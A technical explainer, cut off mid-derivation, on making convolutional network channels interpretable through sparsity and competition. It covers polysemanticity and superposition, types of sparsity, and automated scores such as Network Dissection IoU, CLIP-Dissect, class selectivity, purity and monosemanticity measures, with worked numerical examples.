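# Unsupervised sparsity and winner-take-all constraints for interpretable convolutional features

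## Channels, sparsity and what it means for a feature to specialise

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models for images that turn pixels into increasingly abstract descriptions, layer by layer. Each layer outputs a stack of channels, and each channel records how strongly some learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. Interpretability research tries to find out what those patterns are. This is easiest when a channel specialises, so that it responds to one colour, texture, part or object and to little else. Ordinary training does not require this, and many channels respond to mixtures. Researchers have therefore proposed constraints that push channels to specialise without hand-labelled parts or textures. Most of these constraints work through sparsity, either by making activity rare or by making channels compete for it.

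### Channels and feature maps

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of numbers called weights, often three or five positions wide. The layer places a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each input value by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Repeating this at every position with the same weights produces a grid of activations called the feature map, with high values where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. A channel is one filter together with its output.

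Filters in the first layer operate on pixels, while filters in later layers operate on all the channels of the layer below, which lets them respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues worked out from the weights of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that one channel detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its input window with car windows at the top. Even a small network like AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that made convolutional networks popular, has 1,376 channels to inspect in its five convolutional layers. The literature often calls a channel a "unit" or a "neuron", but *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes channels from neurons, each of which is a single position in a feature map.

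People inspect a channel mainly by looking at what excites it. The simplest way is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the few that produce the highest activations. A heatmap also shows where in an image the channel responds. It is made by enlarging the feature map, which is coarser than the image, and laying it over the picture. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, keep only the regions where the activation is in the channel's top 0.5 per cent. A third method synthesises an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the activation. Done naively, this produces high-frequency noise that excites the channel but looks like nothing recognisable, so practitioners blur the image or penalise fine noise, and jitter, rotate or rescale the picture between steps.

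A channel's top images can mislead because they contain whatever tends to accompany the cause of the activation as well as the cause itself. A synthesised image separates the two, but it often shows only one facet of what the channel responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes an InceptionV1 channel for which a single synthesised image, with eyes and downward curves, suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. A set of images optimised to differ from one another pointed to fur texture instead, and the real images that excited the channel included a spoon of a similar colour and texture.

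A coherent set of top images is also weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random mixtures of neurons had coherent top examples about as often as trained neurons did. For image networks, however, *Feature Visualization* reports that random mixtures often seem interpretable, but less often than individual channels.

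For a few channels, the evidence of specialisation goes well beyond visual inspection. The curve detectors in InceptionV1, each tuned to one orientation, are among the strongest candidates. Olah and colleagues tested them on artificial curves, and rotated real images until one detector stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. They also set weights by hand to implement curve detection and obtained much the same behaviour.

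### Polysemantic channels and superposition

Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in the same network, by contrast, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The synthesised images show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle feature common to all three. A channel that responds to several unrelated concepts, as this one does, is called polysemantic, and a channel that responds to only one is called monosemantic. Here, a concept is something a person can name or point to in an image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural human description.

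A channel can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to several kinds of different-looking balls, and a dog-head detector combines separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, yet a person would still describe each in a word or two. Whether two inputs count as unrelated depends partly on human categories, so nobody can determine it from the activations alone.

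However, one can check how the inputs reach the channel. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) studied channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, which activates strongly for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they measured how much every channel in the preceding layer contributed. The two patterns of contribution had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean identical proportions. They counted channels below 0.5 as polysemantic, so this one was just under the cut-off. When they split all the channels below the cut-off along these routes, the new channels averaged 114 and 125 per cent of the original activation on images of their own class, and small negative values on images of the other.

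Polysemantic channels make it hard to label a network's parts and to trace how it reaches its output. Olah and colleagues point out that if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

The best-known explanation is superposition. Olah and colleagues gave this name to what they saw in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over channels that mostly detect dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea mathematically. It treats a feature as a direction in a layer's space, which has *m* dimensions if the layer has *m* channels. At most *m* directions can be mutually perpendicular, but when *m* is large, far more can be nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore store more features than it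 has channels, but the features would interfere, since one active feature makes others look slightly active too.

A layer with two channels can represent three features, but they interfere when they occur together. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, projecting onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works well only when features seldom coincide. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in small networks trained on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all of them were common, and stored more as they became rare.

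It is not yet known whether large trained networks do the same. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemanticity also has other possible causes. Suppose a layer of two channels stores two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than channels, yet the first channel responds to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists this case and two others. In one, the network represents features non-linearly, and in the other, it composes its representation without separate features.

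According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic units can also arise incidentally from sparse regularisation or from noise. Barez and colleagues add that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Sparse regularisation, which is supposed to separate concepts, may therefore sometimes help to fuse them. How much each cause contributes in a trained network is unknown, and Shi and colleagues found no measurement of it.

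### Three kinds of sparsity

A set of activations is sparse when most of its values are zero, but the zeros can fall in different places. For example, three channels and four images give twelve feature maps, each of which can be reduced to one number, such as its largest activation.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 of 4 images |
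| Channel B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 images |
| Channel C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 images |
| Active channels | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | |

Population sparsity means that few channels are active for any one image, so each column has few active entries. Images 2, 3 and 4 pass and image 1 fails. Lifetime sparsity means that each channel is active on few images, so each row has few active entries. Channels B and C pass and channel A fails.

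Two small changes show that either property can hold without the other. Setting the 7 and the 2 to zero leaves exactly one active channel for every image, so population sparsity holds. But channel A now fires on every image, and B and C are dead units, which never fire. Keeping the 7 and the 2 but setting A's last three values to zero makes each channel fire on one image in four, so lifetime sparsity holds. But image 1 then excites all three channels, and the other images excite none.

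In the first altered table, 4 of the 12 cells are active, so the average density is one third whether it is calculated by row or by column. The difference lies in how evenly the activity spreads. For this reason, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, in *Sparse Filtering*, add a further property, high dispersal, which requires all channels to have roughly the same mean squared activation. In the first altered table, channel A has a mean square of 21.5 and the other two have zero, so the table is far from meeting this requirement. They argue that population sparsity and high dispersal together produce lifetime sparsity, because the many zeros are then spread evenly across channels. The argument is approximate, since one strong activation can contribute as much to a mean square as many weak ones.

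Spatial sparsity concerns the inside of a single feature map. It holds when a channel is active at few positions within an image, as in this map of 16 positions, of which 3 are active:

```
0  0  0  0
0  9  1  0
0  2  0  0
0  0  0  0
```

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, impose the strictest form of spatial sparsity by keeping only the largest value in each map, here the 9. This does not determine lifetime or population sparsity. A channel that fires at exactly one position in every image has maximal spatial sparsity but no lifetime sparsity. If every channel behaves this way, each image activates every channel, although perhaps only one is active at any given position. Claims about population sparsity therefore have to specify whether active channels are counted per image or per position.

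The constraints are imposed in the hope that a channel which fires rarely, and while most others are silent, will represent one thing that a person can recognise. Ngiam and colleagues compare a sparse code to a list of the objects in a picture, since many objects could appear but only a few do. If a handful of channels must account for each image, it seems reasonable to expect each channel to represent a meaningful part of it.

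But a channel that is rarely active can still have more than one meaning. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, two of which are digital clocks and cauliflowers. A channel that responded to all images of these two classes and nothing else would be active on about 0.2 per cent of the images. It would be polysemantic even if it were the only active channel each time. A channel for the colour green, by contrast, is easy to name even though it fires on a large share of all photographs. Sparsity can at best make single meanings more likely, and experiments are needed to find out how much it does so in practice.

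### Two meanings of "without labels"

Much of the early work on sparse features used autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input. An encoder turns the input into an intermediate description, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. In the convolutional version, the code is a stack of feature maps, and training reduces the squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. One useless solution to this task is to copy the pixels into the feature maps and back. Makhzani and Frey observed this copying with 16 filters on photographs of house numbers, even when they randomly deleted 20 per cent of the input and half of the hidden units during training. Their sparsity rules are a remedy for this problem.

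In current interpretability work, a sparse autoencoder usually takes as input the activations of another, already trained network. Its code has more units, called latents, than the layer it reads, but only a few are active at a time. The decoder reconstructs the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent. Researchers hope the latents will be closer to monosemantic than the original channels.

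Neither kind of autoencoder uses labels in training, but "without labels" can mean two things. Training is fully unsupervised when it uses no labels of any kind. This is true of winner-take-all autoencoders and sparse filtering, whose inventors used labels only afterwards, to train a simple classifier that measured how useful the features were. In the second case, the network learns from class labels, such as "cauliflower" or "kitchen", but nobody annotates parts, textures or other concepts inside the images. Zhou and colleagues describe object detectors that emerge this way in networks trained only to recognise scenes.

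Sparsity penalties added to a classifier's loss belong to the second situation, as do losses that tie a channel to one object part, because the classifier still learns from class labels. Competition between channels occurs in both situations. Sparse autoencoders are harder to place. Fitting one requires no labels, but the network whose activations it is fitted to may have learned from class labels, or from a self-supervised task such as colouring grey photographs, where the original colours serve as the targets.

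The difference affects how much of a channel's specialisation can be credited to a constraint, because class labels are often concepts themselves. If a channel near the output of an ImageNet classifier responds only to cauliflowers, it may well do so because of the label "cauliflower", with or without sparsity. But a lamp detector in a network trained only on scene labels did not come from a label for lamps, and a pen-stroke detector in an autoencoder trained only on unlabelled digits did not come from a label for pen strokes.

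## Scores computed from a channel's activations

A person can judge what a few dozen channels detect, such as lamps, but not every channel of a large network. Researchers have therefore designed scores that a program can compute from a channel's activations over many images. The scores differ mainly in whether they compare the activations with labelled pixels, words, class labels or the other images that excite the same channel. All of them can be high for a channel that responds to several concepts, and most can be low for a channel that a person could easily name.

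### Overlap with labelled pixels

The best-known score comes from *Network Dissection* by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), which Zhou and colleagues later extended with more experiments. It uses Broden, a dataset that merges five collections of annotated images and covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most others mark individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

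Scoring one channel against one concept takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the channel's feature map.
2. Find the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, counted over all the images. Each channel has its own level, so it does not matter whether its values are generally large or small.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new position a weighted average of the nearest original values.
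4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map is above the level. These form the channel's mask.
5. Count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the labelled area, and the pixels that lie in at least one of them. Add up each count over the images, then divide the first total by the second.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU, which runs from 0 to 1. With M for the mask and L for the labelled area:

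```
IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|
```

The sums cover only images with at least one label in the concept's category. For "wheel", which is a part, these are the images with at least one labelled part.

Suppose there are three such images, each of 16 pixels. In the first, *b* stands for a pixel in both the mask and the wheel, *m* for one in the mask only, and *w* for one in the wheel only:

```
.  w  w  .
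.  b  b  m
.  b  m  m
.  .  .  .
```

In the first image, the intersection is 3 pixels and the union is 8. The second image shows a cat and no wheel, but the channel fires on 4 pixels, which adds 0 to the intersection and 4 to the union. In the third, the channel misses a 4-pixel wheel, which again adds 0 to the intersection and 4 to the union. The IoU over all three images is 3 / (8 + 4 + 4) = 3/16, or about 0.19, so false alarms and misses both reduce it.

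Bau and colleagues give each channel the label with the highest IoU and call it a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which counts each concept once no matter how many channels detect it. The cut-off is lenient, because a mask and a labelled area of the same size need to share only 8 per cent of their area to pass. Good detectors score far higher. For example, a train detector in ResNet-152 has an IoU of 0.293. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

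Unlike recall or precision alone, IoU penalizes both overly broad and overly narrow labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on all pets and nothing else. Only the label "pet" has an IoU of 1, but "animal", which is too broad, also has perfect recall (here the share of the neuron's activity that a label covers). "Dog", which is too narrow, also has perfect precision (the share of the labelled inputs on which the neuron fires).

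A channel with a high IoU can still respond to more than one concept, because the method keeps only the best label. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, one channel counts as a dog detector with an IoU of 0.152, although it also responds to horses. Another counts as an aeroplane detector with an IoU of 0.144, but it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

Conversely, a channel that detects a clear concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. A channel that detects a very common concept will also score badly, because the mask covers only 0.5 per cent of positions. If a colour fills more than an eighth of all pixels, even a channel that fires only on that colour cannot score 0.04, since 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04. The labels are also less reliable in early layers. Human raters accepted 71 per cent of them for interpretable channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer,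 but 37 per cent in the first.

### Rotating the channels

Bau and colleagues used the detector count to test whether individual channels are more interpretable than combinations of them. Rotating a layer's space, which has one axis per channel, replaces each channel with a weighted sum of all the original ones. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. An earlier study had found no difference in interpretability between single high-level units and random combinations of them. If that were right, rotation should leave the number of detectors roughly unchanged.

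Randomly rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent, and partial rotations reduced it by less. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both.

They also checked that a network can learn from rotated channels. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier that was 50.3 per cent accurate and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent with the original channels and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

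Ordinary training therefore aligns concepts with channels far more often than chance would, but classification does not depend on this alignment. The rotated layer is a large-scale version of the two-channel layer that stores its features along the diagonals. The images that most activated a rotated channel did not always reveal the loss of alignment. For some concepts, such as heads, these images looked consistent even though the channel's IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

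Other training choices also affect the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors at similar accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. A fair test of a sparsity constraint should therefore compare networks with the same width and normalisation.

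Bau and colleagues also used the method to compare AlexNets trained on labelled objects or scenes with AlexNets trained without class labels, on ten self-supervised tasks. The network trained on Places365, a set of labelled scenes, had the most unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and those were weak. In a network trained to predict the sounds that accompany video frames, the best texture detector had an IoU of 0.102 and the best object detector, for cars, had 0.063. In one trained to colour grey photographs, the corresponding figures were 0.140 for dotted textures and 0.048 for sky. That network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. The self-supervised tasks date from the mid-2010s, so these results may not apply to later self-supervised models.

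### Words in place of pixel labels

Labelling pixels is expensive and limits the vocabulary to labels chosen in advance. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids both problems by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each produce a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions similar. The method needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

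It begins by computing the similarity between every image and every word with CLIP. It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each feature map over all positions, which leaves one number per image for each channel. Finally, it gives the channel the word that best fits the images with the highest numbers. For a channel *k* with top images B and a candidate word *t*, the basic version of the score is

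```
score(t, k) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)
```

Here p(t | B) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that the word describes all the top images. The second term lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many channels, and λ sets the weight of this term. The preferred version gives the top 100 images gradually decreasing weights and all other images zero weight.

The choice of formula makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng compared formulas on the output units of ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the class names. Their preferred formula gave the correct name, out of 1,000, for 95.0 per cent of units, compared with 15.9 per cent for plain cosine similarity. Of the 267 output units in a scene classifier whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58 per cent correctly and Network Dissection 44 per cent. Even with an image set that contained no dogs, CLIP-Dissect named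 the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units.

Averaging the feature map discards position. A channel with an activation of 16 at one of 16 positions and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a channel with an activation of 1 at all of them. Photographs of wheels usually also contain a vehicle, so a wheel detector is harder to distinguish from a car detector without positions. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that the method has difficulty with low-level concepts and sometimes returns a higher-level label than it should. The averages also cannot show whether a channel stays on the same part of an object, so a separate score called location instability measures this.

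A polysemantic channel can easily score well, because the method returns the best available word for every channel, and a second meaning that appears only below the top 100 images does not affect the result. Output units are a favourable test because each has a single intended meaning. When Oikarinen and Weng had 500 randomly chosen neurons evaluated, the descriptions matched well for 65.5 per cent of them on average.

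### Selectivity and purity for classes

If the images have class labels, one can ask how far a channel favours a single class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience for this purpose. They average the channel's feature map over positions, and then average the result over all images of each class. If μ_max is the largest class average and μ_rest is the mean over the remaining classes, the index is

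```
SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

The score is 0 if the channel responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. A channel that detects green might have a clear meaning and still score near 0 if green things are spread evenly over the classes.

The opposite error can also occur, because with this many classes a second, unrelated meaning hardly changes the index. Suppose a simplified version of the clock-and-cauliflower channel has an average activation of 10 for each of those two ImageNet classes and zero for the other 998. Then μ_max is 10 and μ_rest is 10/999, or about 0.01, so the index is 0.998.

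Class purity handles this case better. In *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini use it for the latents of sparse autoencoders, and the same formula works for any channel that is often at zero. They take all the images that activate a latent and find the most common class among them. If A is the set of activating images, D is the subset from that class and *z* is the activation on an image, then

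```
binary purity   = |D| / |A|
weighted purity = Σ z over D / Σ z over A
```

The clock-and-cauliflower channel has a purity of about 0.5 if both classes have equally many images and excite it equally. Now suppose a latent fires with strength 5 on six cauliflowers and strength 1 on four clocks. Its binary purity is 0.6, while its weighted purity is 30/34, or 0.88, because weak secondary meanings have much less effect on the weighted score.

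Both versions penalise concepts shared across classes, such as wheels, fur or stripes. In one of the unregularised autoencoders that Jacquier and colleagues fitted to CLIP, binary purity on ImageNet averaged 0.22. The shortfall from 1 probably reflects both mixed meanings and legitimate shared features, but the score does not separate them.

### Training for and against selectivity

Selective channels are not necessarily the ones a network depends on. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting a channel's output to zero and measuring the damage. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, more selective channels were if anything less important, with a correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and damage. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a similar result for a trained ResNet-50, where removing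 the most class-selective channels reduced accuracy less than removing random ones.

Ablation has a weakness, however. If several channels store the same information, removing one does little harm even though the information is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They averaged the index over the channels of each layer and then over layers, and added this average to the loss:

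```
loss = classification loss − α × mean SI
```

A positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 lowered the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. An α of −3 lowered the index to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as without the extra term. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing the index twentyfold lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

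Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested. At an α of 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

The penalty might only have rotated selectivity away from the individual channels, as in the experiment of Bau and colleagues. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the linear combinations of channels with the highest selectivity. The maximum they found also declined as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had removed some selectivity and not just moved it. However, the maximum stayed much the same in the last two convolutional layers.

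Greater selectivity did not come from sparsity either. At an α of 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen, most channels were still active on at least 80 per cent of inputs. A channel can thus strongly favour one class even if it is active on most inputs, and sparsity itself cannot explain the losses in accuracy.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function. It may still be useful to someone who wants readable channels, since these experiments measured accuracy, not readability. Morcos and colleagues also state that they did not examine selectivity for features other than classes, so a constraint that produced clean detectors for textures or shared parts might reduce accuracy less.

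The results show that selectivity, usefulness and interpretability are separate properties. The clock-and-cauliflower channel is selective but responds to two different things, a channel that responds to green can be easy to interpret without being selective, and a rotated layer is as useful as the original but has far fewer detectors.

### Similarity between activating images

The Monosemanticity Score requires no labels for the images. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, start from the idea that the images that excite a monosemantic unit should resemble one another. They measure resemblance with a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, by taking the cosine similarity *s* between the embeddings of two images. They rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and weight each pair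 of images by the product of its two rescaled activations, written *a*:

```
MS = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m     (over all pairs of different images)
```

Jacquier and colleagues give the score in this form. Pach and colleagues print a formula that divides by the number of pairs instead, but with that formula a unit that fires on few images could never score near 1, which conflicts with the scores of 1.00 they report for such units. They also describe the score as a weighted average, which matches the form above.

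For example, suppose a channel's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of parrots, 0.5 for one of a ruler and 0 for one of a beach. The similarity is 0.9 between the parrot photographs and 0.1 between each of them and the ruler photograph. The score is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4), or 0.48. If the channel did not respond to the ruler, the score would be 0.9. In a large user study, the score matched people's choice of the more focused set of images in 79.0 per cent of cases.

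The rescaling makes it hard to compare sparse units with dense ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 images fully activate a unit and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, while all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If the unit's activation is zero on the other 990 images, it scores 0.9. If its activations instead range from negative to positive, as they can in a layer without a ReLU, rescaling may change a typical activation near zero to 0.5. The 990 images then dominate the average, and the score falls to 0.0003 even though the top ten images are the same.

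In each layer of CLIP that Pach and colleagues examined, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latent of an autoencoder of the same width scored at least 0.57. The latents may well be more coherent, but their scores also rise because most of their activations are exactly zero, which may explain part of the gap.

The score also depends on the encoder. In some encoders the embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images look similar. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found an average similarity between images of 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. A unit that fired at random would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP. Scores from different encoders are not comparable, and a unit that mixes concepts can still score well if the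 encoder places them close together.

Filus and Pokuciński's alternative, published in July 2026, needs neither labels nor an outside encoder. They call it the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after the psychologist whose model of similarity inspired it, and it measures activation coherence. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, where "active" means above that latent's average activation in training. For each latent, it then takes pairs of images that activate it and computes the overlap of their sets:

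```
overlap = latents active on both images / latents active on either image
```

The latent's score is the average overlap, estimated from up to 1,000 pairs. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates those for wings, beaks, feathers and grass, the overlap is 3/5. The reasoning is that a latent for wings tends to fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent with unrelated meanings fires alongside different latents for each meaning.

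One latent in their DINOv3 autoencoder responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. It scored only 0.05 on the new measure, activation coherence, but about 0.3 on the Monosemanticity Score, which is high for such a mixed set of images. Filus and Pokuciński also tested both measures by deleting the latents most relevant to a class and recording how far a simple classifier's accuracy on that class fell. With one latent deleted, average coherence predicted the fall better than the Monosemanticity Score for autoencoders fitted to CLIP (a correlation of 0.78 against 0.72), but worse for DINOv3 (0.84 against 0.88) and BLIP2 (0.72 against 0.82).

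Activation coherence depends on which other latents are active, so it can be misleading. A latent for the colour red may fire on cars, tomatoes and sunsets, which each activate different other latents, and score badly despite its single meaning. Duplicate latents can score well despite responding to unrelated things. Suppose 30 latents all fire on both boats and food, and each image activates two other latents of its own. A boat image and a food image then share 30 of 34 active latents, an overlap of 0.88, and all 30 duplicates score well. Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking how much the embeddings of the activating images vary, as a safeguard against such degenerate patterns.

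### The scores compared

| Score | What it measures | Labels or outside model | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU (Network Dissection) | Overlap between a channel's strongest activations and a labelled concept | Pixel labels for a fixed list of concepts | Keeps only the best label, so a second meaning can go unnoticed |
| CLIP-Dissect | Fit between a word and the images that most excite a channel | CLIP and a list of words | Discards position and finds a word for every channel |
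| Class selectivity index | Gap between the favourite class and the average of the rest | Class labels | Stays near 1 for two unrelated classes among many |
| Class purity | Share of activating images, or of activation, from the most common class | Class labels | Low for clear concepts that cut across classes |
| Monosemanticity Score | Similarity of activating images, weighted by activation | An image encoder | Depends on the encoder's geometry and rises with sparsity itself |
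| Activation coherence | Overlap between the sets of latents active on a latent's images | None beyond the autoencoder's own activations | High for duplicate latents that share the same mixture of meanings |

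## Sparsity penalties added to the training loss

One way to make activity rare is to add a sparsity penalty, a term in the training loss that grows with the activations. Training then keeps a channel active only where the activity lowers the reconstruction or classification loss by more than it raises the penalty.

### The sparse coding objective

The idea became influential through a model of the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at one position, orientation and scale. They treated an image *I* as a weighted sum of patterns φ, with weights *a* that change from image to image, and searched for the patterns that minimise

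```
E = Σ (I − Σ a_i φ_i)² + λ Σ S(a_i / σ)
```

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is the sparsity penalty, where λ sets its strength and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three functions for *S* (|x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²)), and all gave similar results. With |x|, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, known as the L1 penalty.

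Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the patterns fixed and finds the weights that minimize the loss for each image. During this step, overlapping patterns suppress one another's weights, a form of lateral inhibition. The second step adjusts the patterns to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field also rescaled each pattern to keep the variance of its weights constant. Without a rule like this, halving every weight and doubling every pattern would halve the L1 penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged, so training could lower the penalty without making the weights sparser.

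They trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs. Nearly every pattern became a short edge with a single orientation and scale, similar to the edges the cortical cells prefer but less elongated (1.3 times as long as wide, against about 2). The learned patterns gave weights with lower entropy than the random starting patterns did (4.0 bits instead of 4.6) and higher kurtosis (20 instead of 7), which means more values near zero and a few large ones. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the image variance. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance and has no sparsity cost, produced patterns spread over the whole patch.

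The method also recovered the true components of artificial images that Olshausen and Field had built from a few known parts, even when the parts were not perpendicular. Sparsity can therefore reveal how images are composed if they are sums of a few parts. On photographs, the method found edges, which a person can easily describe, but the patterns in its single layer were far simpler than wheels or faces.

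The convolutional form replaces each weight with a feature map *z* and each pattern with a small filter *f*:

```
E = Σ (I − Σ_k f_k * z_k)² + λ Σ_k Σ_p |z_k(p)|
```

The operation * places a copy of the filter at every position *p*, scaled by the map's value there, and adds up the copies. One channel can therefore represent the same edge at two positions, which would require two patterns in the patch version. The penalty sums over all channels and positions, so it is the same whether the zeros come from inactive channels or from inactive positions within active ones.

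*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) compares a set of patterns learned by sparse coding with the filters of a convolutional network. About 4 per cent of the patterns were active on a typical image, and most were active less than 5 per cent of the time, so the code had both population and lifetime sparsity. The paper calls the patterns more interpretable than the filters and illustrates this with patterns that match semantic categories.

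### Why an L1 penalty favours particular axes

Classification does not depend on whether concepts line up with single channels, as the rotation experiments of Bau and colleagues showed. An L1 penalty does. Suppose a layer of two channels represents one feature as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1). Rotating the layer by 45 degrees preserves all the information but raises the cost:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total L1 cost | Total squared cost |
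|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel per feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 | 2 |

A penalty on the squares of the activations is the same whether or not each feature has its own channel, so it favors neither arrangement. The L1 penalty is lower when each feature has its own channel.

This argument assumes that the features appear separately. If they always appear together, the separate channels have activations (1, 1) and an L1 penalty of 2, while a rotated channel that points along the diagonal represents the pair with a penalty of 1.41. When the features sometimes appear alone and sometimes together, separate channels have a lower penalty than rotated ones only if joint appearances are less than about 1.4 times as frequent as solo appearances of each feature. An L1 penalty thus favours channels that represent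 whatever tends to occur together in the data. If wheels nearly always come with car bodies, a single channel for both may give the lowest penalty. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

### Shrinkage and dead units

The L1 penalty also changes how strongly channels respond. Consider a single activation *a* whose best value for reconstruction would be *b*, and minimise

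```
½(a − b)² + λ|a|
```

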